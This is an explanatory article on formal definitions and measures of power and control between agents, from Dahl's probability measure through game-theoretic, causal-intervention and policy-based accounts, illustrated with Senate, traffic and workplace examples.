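# Formal definitions of power and control between agents

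## What does it mean for one agent to have power over another?

An agent has power over another when it can affect what the other does or receives. An agent is anything that chooses between acts, such as a person, a committee, a firm or a government. The idea of power is ancient, but attempts to define it mathematically, and precisely enough to measure it, date mostly from the 1950s. Political scientists, economists and mathematicians then wanted to determine how much power a president has over a legislature, or which of two senators has more. They produced several conflicting definitions, and later work in game theory and causal modelling has added more.

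Writers on power still commonly start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 essay *The Concept of Power*, as Baldwin observes in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Dahl describes two scenes. In the first, a man stands on a street corner and tells himself that he commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all keep right, but Dahl remarks that most people would think the man mentally ill if he claimed the credit. In the second, a policeman stands at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead and orders the cars to turn. They turn, and it seems plain that he has power over the drivers.

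Dahl's rough idea is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". Suppose a policeman and a man on the corner each give drivers a command, and the drivers do what the command says. A record of what happened would look the same in both cases, but only the policeman's command changed what the drivers did. Any definition of power has to distinguish these cases, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the command. Much of the later difficulty in defining power comes from that comparison.

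Baldwin thinks the word "get" implies that A intends the effect, as when a parent tells a son to have his hair cut. But Dahl says explicitly that his measure does not depend on A's intent. This broader reading is more useful because it covers cases like a patrol car parked by the road, which slows traffic even if the officer inside has only stopped for lunch.

### Power over, power to, and power nobody uses

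The policeman has power over the drivers. He also has the power to clear a blocked street, and this second description mentions only an agent and an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets out the two traditions behind these phrases. For the sociologist Max Weber, power was the probability that someone in a social relationship could carry out his will despite resistance, which is power over. For Thomas Hobbes it was a person's present means to obtain some future good, which is power to. (Hobbes turns up on both sides. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, points to an earlier book of his in which power is only the excess of one man's power over another's.)

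Philosophers disagree about whether power to or power over is more basic. Abizadeh argues for power to. He thinks people treat all social power as power over because they confuse it with the capacity to overcome resistance. Much social power doesn't involve overcoming resistance. For example, a woman who can get a barn built because her village will help her has social power without having to overcome anyone. He therefore defines social power as the capacity, in a given social setting, to bring about outcomes with the help of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. *Power to and power over* (2012) defends a milder view, that the two phrases refer to two aspects of a single concept. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the opposite side, hold that the concepts are fundamentally different and that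 nobody should try to merge them.

We can mostly set this dispute aside when defining power exactly. Power over B is a power to bring about an act of B's or a payoff that B receives. This phrasing does expose a weakness that Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, criticizes in Dahl's definition. If A has power over B when A *can* get B to act, and "can" just means "has the power to", then the definition is circular. The formal definitions avoid this by replacing "can" with something else, such as a probability or a list of the acts open to A. Parietti would not be satisfied, since he thinks conditions for detecting power do not tell us what power is. He may be right, but someone who wants to measure power needs those conditions anyway.

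Having power also differs from using it. A policeman with his arms folded could still redirect the traffic if he chose. The political scientist William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, therefore describes power as potential cause. Wartenberg, whom Prates quotes in *Power in Game Theory*, explains the difference in terms of B's "action-environment", roughly the circumstances that leave B with the options it has. A has power over B if A controls that environment in some fundamental way, and A exercises the power by using this control to change it. Recognising power only where someone visibly exercises it is what Parietti, borrowing a label from the philosopher Peter Morriss, calls the exercise fallacy. Prates himself assumes in his model that an agent with power always uses it, because using it benefits the agent. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but excludes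 cases where an agent has power and does not use it.

### What a full statement of power includes

"The President has power over Congress" is true but tells us very little, so Dahl wanted a statement about power to name six things. The first two are the actor A, who holds the power, and the respondent B, over whom A holds it. The base is whatever A can draw on, such as a president's patronage, constitutional veto or charm. The means is what A does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of B's acts that the power extends to, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The amount is a probability. In Dahl's example, there is a nine in ten chance that the Senate will not override a veto if the President promises a judgeship to five key senators.

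The policeman's base is the law and the fine for breaking it, and his means is a raised arm. His scope is small, since he can make drivers turn left but not sell their cars.

An agent's base of power is its resources, such as an army's tanks or a candidate's money. Dahl sensibly argues that differences in base matter to a comparison of power only because we expect them to produce differences in what respondents do. If we could observe the responses directly, we would not need to look at the base. Morriss called reducing power to resources the vehicle fallacy. Dowding, who discusses it in connection with Amartya Sen's work on capabilities, thinks it is no fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way.

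Dahl also used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. That would cause confusion when comparing several definitions, so the following terms have fixed meanings from here on. *Power over* is A's capacity to affect what another agent does or receives. *Power to* is the capacity to bring about an outcome, whether or not it affects anyone else. *Control* is power over a stated variable, which may be an act, an outcome or a payoff, and each definition must include the conditions for having it.

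### Probabilities and causal graphs

The definitions draw on a small stock of ideas from probability, causal modelling and game theory.

The conditional probability of x given w, written P(x | w), is the share of cases with w in which x also happens. Suppose the policeman signals to 200 cars and 190 of them turn. Then P(turn | signal) = 0.95. If one car in ten turns when he gives no signal, P(turn | no signal) = 0.10. For the man on the corner, the two probabilities would be equal, because drivers keep to the right just as often when he issues no command. Dahl's measure, M, is the difference between two such probabilities.

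In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. If drivers obey the policeman, the graph contains the arrow signal → turn. Suppose instead that the drivers ignore him, and that roadworks close the road ahead on one day in ten. On those days his sergeant sends him out to signal, and the road crew puts up a diversion sign, which the drivers follow. The graph now has the arrows roadworks → signal and roadworks → sign → turn, with no arrow from the signal to the turn. The roadworks are a common cause of the signal and the turn, so the two are correlated even though neither affects the other. The recorded figures could still be 0.95 and 0.10.

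An intervention separates the two situations. To intervene on the signal is to set it from outside, say by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether the policeman signals, so that the roadworks no longer determine it. In the graph this deletes the arrow into the signal and leaves every other arrow alone. The notation is do(signal). If the drivers follow only the sign, 95 per cent of them turn on the one day in ten with roadworks and 10 per cent on the other nine, whatever the policeman does:

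P(turn | do(signal)) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.185

P(turn | do(no signal)) comes to 0.185 as well. The signal makes no difference, although the observed gap between 0.95 and 0.10 looked enormous.

### Games

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of a set of players, the policies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of policies. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule for what to do in each situation the player may face, such as "turn if the policeman signals, otherwise go straight". A payoff is a number for how good the result is for that player. A best reply is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others are doing. For example, if everyone else keeps to the right, keeping to the right is a driver's best reply. When every player's policy is a best reply to the rest, the combination is a Nash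 equilibrium. Everyone keeping to the right is one, and everyone keeping to the left is another. The man on the corner has no effect on the drivers because each keeps to the right in response to the others.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two suspects, A and B, separately. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which counts as defecting. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

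| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is A's best reply either way, and the same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated.

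Prates models a difference in power as one player's ability to remove the other's options. If A is the stronger criminal, he forbids B to confess and then confesses himself, so with the payoffs above A gets 5 and B gets 0. Prates concludes that no Nash equilibrium remains, which seems too strong. The old equilibrium is gone, but the new outcome is an equilibrium of the smaller game, because B can only stay silent and A's best reply is to confess.

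Even without any such ban, each player has considerable power over the other's payoff. When A switches from cooperating to defecting, B loses 3 if B is cooperating and 4 if B is defecting. The same switch by B changes B's own payoff by only 2 or 1. But if they play once and choose without seeing each other's move, A's choice does not affect B's action.

### Where the definitions part company

A definition of A's power over B has to specify whether A controls B's act, B's payoff or the outcome for the whole group, because the choice can change how much power A is found to have. Riker compared five formal definitions published between 1954 and 1962 and found at least four distinct meanings. He imagined three people with equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing each other. The voting index of Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik gives each of them a third of the power,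 while Dahl's measure gives zero for every pair. Both results are correct, because the index measures power over outcomes and Dahl's measures power over other people.

Dahl saw that his traffic examples call for a distinction between association and causation, but he deliberately avoided the issue because he thought its philosophical problems had no accepted solution. Riker thought disagreements about power came from disagreements about causation. Most later writers assume that A must cause something and thereby make a difference. Abizadeh (2025) rejects both requirements in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, arguing that an agent can play a causal role without making a difference, and that some power works with no causal role at all. If he is right, defining "power over" as a capacity to make a difference leaves some power out.

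Dahl originally made it a necessary condition of power that A's attempt come before B's response. This excludes cases where B acts in anticipation, such as a driver who slows down before a bend where he expects a speed trap. The political theorist Carl Friedrich had described such anticipated reactions in 1937. As Baldwin recounts, Dahl changed his definition in 1976 to include them, following his student Jack Nagel. Under the revised definition, A's preferences cause B's response, and A need not have acted yet.

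Finally, it is hard to show from data that A has power over B, because no one can observe the same driver at the same moment both with and without the policeman's signal. Dahl conceded from the outset that his formal definition presupposes observations that may seldom be possible. The figures of 0.95 and 0.10 fit a policeman whom everyone obeys as well as they fit one whom everyone ignores, so an observer who has only those counts cannot tell which is the case. To find out, the observer would have to toss the coin each morning or know about the diversion sign.

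## How did the first formal definitions measure power?

Dahl's measure compares how likely B's response is when A acts with how likely it is when A does not. If w is A's act and x is B's response, then:

p1 = P(B does x | A does w)

p2 = P(B does x | A does not do w)

M = p1 − p2

The M stands for *Macht*, German for power. In Dahl's example, he would like a student called Jones to read a certain book over the holidays. Left alone, Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading it. If his professor asks him politely, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M is 0. If the professor then threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

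The two cases differ only in the means the professor uses, so M measures the effect of one particular act. To make it measure what A can do, we would have to choose one of A's acts, and the most effective seems the natural choice. M also depends on what A does instead. Suppose the professor always either threatens Jones with failure or promises him a top mark, and either one works 99 times in 100. Then Jones is just as likely to read the book without the threat as with it, so M for the threat is 0, even though the professor can almost always get him to read it.

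Dahl's other example is a president who appeals on national television for a tax increase. The Senate votes for the increase with probability 0.4 if he makes the appeal and 0.1 if he doesn't, so M = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The Senate will still probably vote no after the appeal, and it might have voted yes without one. The formula only requires that B would otherwise have been less likely to do something, which is a weaker condition than getting B to do what B "would not otherwise do".

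M is 1 when B always does x after w and never does it otherwise. It is 0 when p1 and p2 are equal, meaning x is statistically independent of w, and Dahl says that no power relation exists in that case. M can also be negative, down to −1, which Dahl calls negative power. In his example, he asks his son to stay home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn, and the boy inevitably goes swimming, though he would have stayed home if nobody had asked. Dahl thought the Legion of Decency, a Catholic body that condemned films, sometimes had negative power over moviegoers.

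Negative power can still be useful. Riker points out that a father who knows about the spite can order the opposite of what he wants. *Various Concepts of Power* (1976) applies the same reasoning to votes. Someone whose support makes a bill less likely to pass would pretend to oppose it, which presumably works until the others notice.

The sign of M also depends on which response the researcher calls x. In another of Dahl's examples, Congress is more likely to defeat a bill if the bill is part of the President's programme. If x is the defeat of the bill, M is positive, even though the President wanted it to pass.

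### Dahl's three conditions

Dahl lists three necessary conditions for a power relation.

1. There is a time lag, however small, between A's act and B's response.
2. There is some connection between A and B.
3. A's act changes the probability of B's response, so M is not 0.

He defends the time lag with the case of a company president whose top officials comply at once with every policy he announces. He seems to run the company, until an investigator learns that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him beforehand. Dahl thought that a full record of when each Soviet leader took a position on each issue would similarly show who was in charge. (He later gave up the requirement that A act first.)

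The connection condition rules out what Dahl calls action at a distance. He leaves "connection" undefined because he wants it only as a quick way to discard pairs of people who have no means of affecting each other. The condition rules out little else. In *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence* (1955), the political scientist James March warned that similar behavior by the premiers of Hungary and Romania isn't enough to show that either influences the other. The two were surely connected, but both may have been following Moscow.

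Dahl presents the change in probability as a restatement of his intuitive idea. In the Jones example, he also assumes that nothing else relevant in Jones's environment has changed. Without that assumption, Jones might have read the book because a friend recommended it on the day of the threat. The formula p1 − p2 has no term for this assumption, which appears only in the example.

### Why there is no single scale of power

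M measures how much more likely a response becomes. It leaves out how many people respond and how much A can get them to do. Dahl would have liked one number covering all three, but concluded there was no valid way to construct it.

His example compares his own power with that of the New Haven police. He can get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to 1, when they would rather leave for New York. The police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. We could measure each one's power by multiplying the number of people by the change in probability, but then one student kept in town would count the same as one car moved on time, and the definition of power gives no basis for treating them as equal.

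Scope is hard to compare even in small cases. Dahl supposes that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. It isn't obvious that Dahl's scope is larger just because it contains two responses and the neighbour's contains one. Under the strictest rule, A's scope is larger than B's only if it contains every response in B's scope and at least one more. This rule is hard to dispute, but it leaves most pairs of people unranked. A looser rule counts responses of a similar kind, but then someone has to decide which responses are similar. Counting respondents raises the same issue, since 49 undergraduates are not equivalent to 49 senators.

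Comparing power by M therefore makes sense only when the actors, means, respondents and responses are comparable, which Dahl thinks must depend on the purpose of the research. He criticises a study of a large Southern city in which researchers asked leaders to pick ten names from a list of forty for a project that needed leaders' approval. The answers suggested that a small group at the top made the key decisions. But the researchers had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, so they could not tell whether the same people led on all of them.

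When everything else is comparable, the person with the larger M has more power. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that at least two thirds of the Democratic senators will support federal aid to education. Nothing Dahl does will change that chance. If Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, puts his full effort behind it, the chance may rise to 0.8. Johnson's M is then 0.2 and Dahl's is 0.

Dahl also writes that the actor with the higher probability of securing the response is more powerful, and he treats this as equivalent to ranking by M. The two rules are equivalent only if p2 is the same for both actors. If one senator raises the chance of a vote from 0.7 to 0.8 and another raises it from 0.1 to 0.6, the first has the higher probability and the second has the higher M. Ranking by M is the better rule because it excludes the 0.7 chance that existed without the first senator's influence.

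### Outcomes, forces and payoffs

Riker describes a definition based on outcomes that March proposed in 1957. Two people in different roles each choose an act, and their choices together produce an outcome. Each person's choice may rule out some outcomes. The person whose choice leaves the smaller set of possible outcomes has at least as much influence as the other.

Suppose a chairman and an ordinary member each vote yes or no on a plan, and the chairman's vote always prevails. If the chairman votes yes, the plan must pass, so only one outcome is possible. If the member votes yes, two outcomes are still possible, because the chairman may vote either way. The chairman therefore has more influence. March's definition also allows ways of measuring a set of outcomes other than counting them. However the set is measured, the definition only compares two people's influence and doesn't say how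 much either has. Two members who had no effect on the plan would be ranked equal, as would two all-powerful chairmen of separate committees.

March also describes a more practical method for pairs such as husbands and wives. Each person answers a set of questions with two possible answers, then the two must settle their disagreements. The share of disagreements that the more successful person wins indicates the difference in their influence. The method is easy to carry out, but it assumes that all disagreements matter equally.

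The social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright defined power in terms of forces. An act by A produces a force on B to comply, and it may also produce a force to resist. The strength of the act is the force to comply minus the force to resist, and A's power is the strength of the strongest act available to A at the time. Suppose a foreman wants a worker to stay late. A polite request produces a force of 8 to comply and 3 to resist, for a strength of 5. A shouted order produces forces of 12 and 10, for a strength of 2. The foreman's power is 5, because the polite request is the stronger act.

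The psychologist John French had proposed something similar for opinions, which Dahl mentions in a footnote. French took the greatest force that A can induce and subtracted the greatest resistance that B can mobilise. If 10 is the most the worker can manage, French's rule gives the foreman 12 − 10 = 2, because it subtracts the resistance to the order even if he would choose the request. (French later worked on classifying power rather than measuring it. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, set out to define its main types so that they could compare the changes each produces.)

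Riker seems to be mistaken in suggesting that Cartwright's definition would be the same as Dahl's if we could translate the forces into probabilities of compliance and resistance. Both of Cartwright's forces come from A's act, while Dahl's p2 is about what happens without the act. The two measures happen to agree for Jones. After the threat, he complies with probability 0.99 and resists with probability 0.01, so the difference is 0.98, the same as M. But after the President's appeal, the Senate complies with probability 0.4 and resists with probability 0.6, so the difference is −0.2, while M is 0.3.

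Riker also infers that Cartwright's power can be negative. This is possible only if everything A might do would backfire. If A has the option of doing nothing, and doing nothing produces no force either way, then A's best available act has a strength of at least 0.

The sociologist Georg Karlsson defined A's power over B as the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that A can give B by varying its own act, assuming that B always chooses its best act and that nobody else's acts affect B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, B's best act is always to defect, which gives B 5 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, so A's power over B is 4. B's power over A is also 4, so what Karlsson calls their relative power, the difference between the two, is 0. A negative relative power would mean that B has more power over A than A has over B, which is quite different from what a negative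 M means.

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi accepted that a measure of power should include the changes A can cause in B's behaviour, but thought it should also include two costs. He defined the cost of A's power as what A gives up to acquire or use it, and the strength of A's power as what B loses by refusing to do what A wants. He used game theory to develop a different measure of strength for cases where both sides can put pressure on each other, and extended the approach to larger groups in a companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962).

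These costs matter in Jones's case. A professor who fails a student over holiday reading may have to defend the mark before a committee. He avoids this if the threat works, so he bears most of the cost when it fails. An M of 0.98 doesn't measure these costs. Dahl agreed that they were important. Baldwin recounts that Dahl learned of Harsanyi's papers too late to use them in his 1961 book on New Haven, *Who Governs?*, but recommended them in an appendix. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article, now lists strength and costs alongside the base and the means as parts of an adequate description of power.

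### One shopkeeper, three measures

These numbers can differ widely, as a simple example shows. A shopkeeper, B, decides each Sunday whether to open. Opening earns 50. An inspector, A, announces beforehand whether he will fine the shop for opening. In the table, M is the change in the probability that B stays shut, and strength is Harsanyi's cost of refusing, which here is the fine.

| Fine for opening | B earns if shut | What B does if A announces the fine | Karlsson | M | Strength |
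|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Opens and keeps 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 35 | 20 | Stays shut and earns 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 49 | Stays shut and earns 49 | 50 − 49 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a fine of 10, B does best to open no matter what the inspector announces. The inspector can make B poorer but can't get B to close, so Karlsson's measure is 10 and Dahl's is 0. With a fine of 2, B has almost as much to gain from staying shut as from opening, so the small fine is enough to get B to close. Dahl's measure is then at its maximum and Karlsson's is 1. Karlsson's measure therefore ranks the inspector with the fine of 10 as more powerful, while Dahl's ranks the inspector with the fine of 2 higher.

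Karlsson's number is more useful for working out whom B has reason to fear, and Dahl's is more useful for predicting whether the shop will be open. To make that prediction from Harsanyi's strength, we also need to know what complying costs B. A fine of 10 is stronger than a fine of 2, but the fine of 10 fails in the first case, where complying costs B 30 in income, and the fine of 2 succeeds in the last, where complying costs 1.

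None of the three numbers includes the inspector's own costs. *Various Concepts of Power* notes that Karlsson left out the cost of harming the other player, and that Dahl either ignored costs or assumed they were the same for everyone. If it costs the inspector 60 to enforce a fine of 35, he may well not enforce it, and the shopkeeper may guess that he won't.

### Power without a particular act

Measuring M requires an act w that A sometimes performs and sometimes doesn't, but much power doesn't depend on such an act. For example, suppose everyone knows that a professor fails students who skip the reading. He never threatens anyone, and his students read. Since he makes no threats, we can't observe p1. A threat would change little, because the students already read, so M would be close to 0. To see his power, we would have to compare him with a professor who cannot fail anyone.

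The philosopher Philip Pettit (2008), in *Dahl's power and republican freedom*, thinks Dahl's analysis can handle this with some fairly minor corrections and an extension. To cover the President's appeal, "would not otherwise do" should become "would otherwise be less likely to do". The extension is a larger change, which would include power that A exercises without acting at a particular moment, and effects that are more than momentary responses. For example, no single x describes the change in a student who becomes generally deferential. Pettit argues that the extended analysis can define domination, the kind of control that the republican tradition in political philosophy regards as the opposite of freedom. This suggests that the limits of M come more from its choice of w and x than from the idea of comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

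### Riker's two notions of cause

Riker, who blamed the disagreements on causation, thought that the definitions assume two different notions of cause.

Riker took one notion of cause from the philosopher Douglas Gasking, who compared causes to recipes. A causes B if we can make B happen by making A happen. Heat causes iron to glow, for example, because people can make iron glow by heating it. Riker thought this too loose for science. People can't control some causes, and a recipe leaves out the other conditions the effect depends on. Suppose a monopolist restricts supply and the price rises. By this definition, the monopolist caused the rise, but the price would not have risen if demand had collapsed in the same week. The other notion is that a cause is a necessary and sufficient condition, so B happens if and only if A has happened. To find a cause in this sense, we have to list everything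 the effect depends on, including demand.

Riker matched the recipe with power over people and the necessary and sufficient condition with power over outcomes. There may be no recipe by which anyone in a group can make another member do anything, so power over people can be zero throughout the group. But some outcome always occurs and has a complete set of conditions, so he concluded that power over outcomes never disappears. His clearest example of a recipe is Karlsson's measure. His example for necessary and sufficient conditions is the Shapley–Shubik index, in which the voters' shares of power always add up to one. He admitted that the match was less clear for Dahl, Cartwright and March, whom he saw as starting from recipes and struggling towards full explanations.

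Dahl's measure M fits badly on the recipe side, where Riker puts it. M reaches its maximum of 1 when p1 = 1, meaning that A's act is sufficient for the response, and p2 = 0, meaning that the act is necessary. The maximum therefore describes a necessary and sufficient condition, at least within the observed cases. A high M also does not guarantee a recipe. When the drivers obeyed a diversion sign and ignored the policeman, M was still 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, but anyone who tried to turn the traffic by signalling would have failed.

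Riker thought March's definition went wrong in the opposite direction. It concerns outcomes, but the chairman has a recipe for passing the plan, which is to vote yes. In an addendum, Riker tried to derive the Shapley–Shubik index, his best example of the other notion of cause, from necessary conditions alone and got different numbers. He had to add a payoff for casting the deciding vote to make them match, and he conceded that a recipe-like notion of cause had "contaminated" the index.

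The shopkeeper example is harder for Riker's explanation to account for. Riker puts Karlsson and Dahl on the same side, and they would agree about every cause in the example, including that the fine of 10 lowers B's income and doesn't close the shop. But the inspector's power is 10 by Karlsson's measure and 0 by Dahl's, because Karlsson measures B's payoff and Dahl measures B's act.

Riker also overstated how incompatible the definitions are. *Various Concepts of Power* aims to show that approaches like these are often equivalent, though it says it is not trying to refute his "many excellent points". It mentions a link between restricting outcomes and the effect of a player's changing sides, as long as nobody has negative influence. For example, if the chairman switches from yes to no, the probability that the plan passes falls from 1 to 0, while the member's switch changes nothing. This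 ranks the two in the same order as March's definition does.

Riker's first impulse was to drop the concept of power entirely. He expected few of his colleagues to agree, so he asked that anyone who defines power at least say which theory of cause the definition assumes.

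## Does correlation between two agents' actions show control?

Dahl applied his measure to the United States Senate. With James March and David Nasatir, he ranked 34 senators by their influence over the Senate's votes, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. The 34 were all the senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954.

Before a vote, a senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. The effect of his support is P(pass | for) − P(pass | nothing), and the effect of his opposition is P(pass | nothing) − P(pass | against). Dahl adds the two to get a measure he calls M*:

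M* = P(pass | for) − P(pass | against)

Suppose a bill passes with probability 0.5 if a senator does nothing, 0.6 if he works for it and 0.2 if he works against it. His support raises the probability by 0.1, his opposition lowers it by 0.3, and M* is 0.4.

The probability for doing nothing cancels out, which helped the researchers because nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote. They had only the roll calls, which list who voted yes and no, so they treated each senator's vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand.

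In the end they compared the senators in pairs. For example, Walter George counts as more influential than William Knowland if George's changing sides affects a bill's chances more than Knowland's does, both when the other man favours the bill and when he opposes it. If we ignore negative power, this reduces to whether the Senate is more likely to pass a bill that George favours and Knowland opposes than one that Knowland favours and George opposes. Only the bills on which the two men disagreed affect the result.

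Thirty-four senators make 561 pairs. The researchers tabulated 158 of them (28 per cent) for foreign policy and 206 (37 per cent) for tax and economic policy. George ranked first on tax. Only he, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the high group on both subjects. Pat McCarran was in the high group on tax but last on foreign policy. Dahl thought the results roughly matched what people already knew about the Senate.

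### The chameleon and the satellite

Dahl saw a serious problem with using votes in this way. A senator could be what Dahl called a chameleon, taking no position beforehand and voting the way he expects the majority to vote. If he always guesses correctly, he gets the highest possible rank, although he has no influence on anyone.

Suppose the Senate passes half of all bills and the chameleon guesses right 90 per cent of the time. Over 200 bills, his record looks like this:

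| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Chameleon votes yes** | 90 | 10 |
| **Chameleon votes no** | 10 | 90 |

Bills pass 90 per cent of the time when he votes yes and 10 per cent of the time when he votes no, so M = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To find out whether he has any influence, we can imagine tossing a coin to decide each of his votes. This gives the causal counterpart of Dahl's measure:

M(do) = P(x | do(w)) − P(x | do(not w))

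The coin is unrelated to a bill's prospects, so half the bills he votes for will pass, and so will half the bills he votes against. M(do) is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, ignoring the rare bill decided by a single vote.

Dahl says that common sense would give the Senate power over the chameleon, and not the other way round. The chameleon votes yes on 90 per cent of the bills that pass and 10 per cent of those that fail, so M is 0.8 in both directions and can't capture this difference. M(do) can, because changing how the other senators intended to vote would usually lead the chameleon to notice and change his own vote, while changing his vote would have no effect on theirs.

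A satellite is a chameleon who copies one particular person. Dahl imagined that Hoey took no positions of his own and always followed George, though he stressed that he had no evidence of this. Suppose George's support raises a bill's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. His M and M(do) are then both 0.5, provided he doesn't choose his side based on the bill's prospects. Hoey always votes the same way as George, so his M is also 0.5, but his M(do) is 0. George's position is a common cause of Hoey's vote and the Senate's decision. Comparing the senators in pairs can't distinguish the two, because they never disagree and have identical records against everyone else.

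Dahl thought the conceptual problem was easy. If researchers knew when a senator was acting as a chameleon, they could count him as doing nothing and calculate M* only from bills that he really worked for or against. The practical problem was harder, since identifying chameleons would require observing senators before each vote. He doubted that such observations would ever exist in large numbers, and if they didn't exist for the Senate, he wondered where they would. Macrae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, also emphasised how hard it is to define power in a measurable way.

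Better observation would not fully solve the conceptual problem either. A senator might give speeches and lobby his colleagues only for bills he expects to pass and only against bills he expects to fail, so that he can claim credit afterwards. If he judges a bill's prospects as well as the chameleon does and persuades nobody, his M* is still 0.8. Dahl's correction would not exclude him, because he does work for and against bills, and does so before the vote. The correlation comes from how he chooses which bills to work on, and an intervention removes that choice.

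### Control without correlation

Correlation can also be absent when control is present. A whip is a party official who persuades members of parliament to vote with the party. Suppose that:

x = u − a + e

Here u is the number of extra members who would vote against the government if left alone, a is the number the whip persuades not to, and e is a small random change due to things like illness. The result, x, is how many more votes than usual go against the government.

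The whip finds out u before each vote and talks round exactly that many members, so a = u. Then x = u − u + e = e. Suppose u is 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability, and e is 2 or −2 at random. The number of votes against the government stays within 2 of the usual figure whether the whip talks round nobody or 20 members, and a and x are uncorrelated in the records.

Setting a from outside gives a different result. If the whip is made to persuade nobody, x averages 10. If he is made to persuade 20 people every time, x averages −10. We can also apply a measure like Dahl's to the probability of fewer than five extra votes against the government. In the records this always happens, so M is 0. Its probability is 1/3 under do(a = 0) and 1 under do(a = 20), so M(do) is 2/3. Dahl's rule that there is no power relation when the two acts are statistically independent would wrongly classify this whip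 as powerless.

Correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Suppose the whip only has time to talk round half of the extra opponents, so a = u/2. Then x = u/2 + e = a + e, so each additional member he talks round goes with one more vote against the government. Each conversation prevents a hostile vote, but the records make him look as if he is causing rebellions because he talks round more members when more of them want to rebel.

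In the Senate ranking, too, a majority leader who worked only for bills in trouble might have a poor record of passing them, even if many would have failed without him.

### Control by a policy

Intervening on the whip's act is enough to reveal his control, but intervening on an agent's act isn't always enough. Suppose a guard, B, opens a gate when exactly one of two lamps is lit. A coin toss decides whether the first lamp is lit, and A operates the second.

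| Coin's lamp | A's lamp | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | shut |
| dark | lit | open |
| lit | dark | open |
| lit | lit | shut |

If 1 means lit or open and 0 means dark or shut, the rule is x = a XOR u, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when the two values differ and 0 when they are the same.

If someone forces A's lamp to be lit, the gate opens whenever the coin's lamp is dark. If someone forces it to be dark, the gate opens whenever the coin's lamp is lit. The gate opens half the time in both cases, so M(do) is 0.

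But if A can see the coin's lamp before acting, A can decide what the guard does every time. A makes the two lamps differ to open the gate and match to keep it shut. The records would not show this control even if A wanted the gate open on some days and shut on others. Whatever A wants, A's lamp is lit half the time, because the coin's lamp is, so knowing only whether A's lamp was lit would not help anyone predict what the guard would do.

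To detect A's control, we have to intervene on A's policy:

P(open | do(make the lamps differ)) − P(open | do(make the lamps match)) = 1 − 0 = 1

More generally, we can measure A's control over x as the probability of x under the policy open to A that makes it most likely, minus its probability under the one that makes it least likely. This difference can't be smaller than M(do) for any two of A's acts, because doing the same act whatever A sees is also a policy. If A can't see the coin's lamp, the gate opens half the time under every policy, and the difference is 0. So A's control depends on what A can see as well as on what A can do. The chameleon has no control by this measure either, since no rule for casting his vote would change the outcome.

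The whip also benefits from having a policy. If he always persuaded 10 people, x would still range from −12 to 12. By matching a to u, he keeps x between −2 and 2, which he could not do with any fixed number.

Looking at policies also helps with the professor who never threatens anyone, but whose students read because they know he fails those who don't. If fewer of them would read once they knew his policy was to pass everyone, his existing policy gives him power over them, even in a year when he fails nobody.

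### Which way does the cause run?

These calculations assume the direction of causation, for example that the lamps affect the guard and not the reverse. Herbert Simon proposed a formal way to define this direction in papers published in 1952 and 1953.

Simon's idea, as *Herbert Simon’s Causality* explains it, is to look at which equations we need to determine each variable. X comes before Y in the causal ordering if X appears in the smallest set of equations that determines Y, but Y does not appear in the smallest set that determines X. Suppose an employer sets an overtime bonus, b, and the workers choose their hours of overtime, h, in response:

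b = 4

h = 3b

The first equation alone gives b, but we need both equations to find h, which is 12. The bonus therefore comes before the hours in the order of solution, and the employer controls the hours through the bonus. This asymmetry does not depend on any correlation or on which happened first, so it can hold even between simultaneous events.

Now suppose that a union fixes the hours at 12 and the employer has to pay whatever bonus the workers require:

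h = 12

h = 3b

The solution is the same, but the hours now come first and the union controls the bonus. If we saw only a bonus of 4 and 12 hours of overtime, we could not tell which system was correct. The systems differ in how they respond to an intervention, since changing the bonus changes the hours in the first system, while changing the hours changes the bonus in the second.

The two variables can also depend on each other, so that neither comes first. Suppose the employer cuts the bonus as overtime rises, so that b = 10 − h/2, while the workers still choose h = 3b. The solution is again a bonus of 4 and 12 hours of overtime, but we need both equations to find either number.

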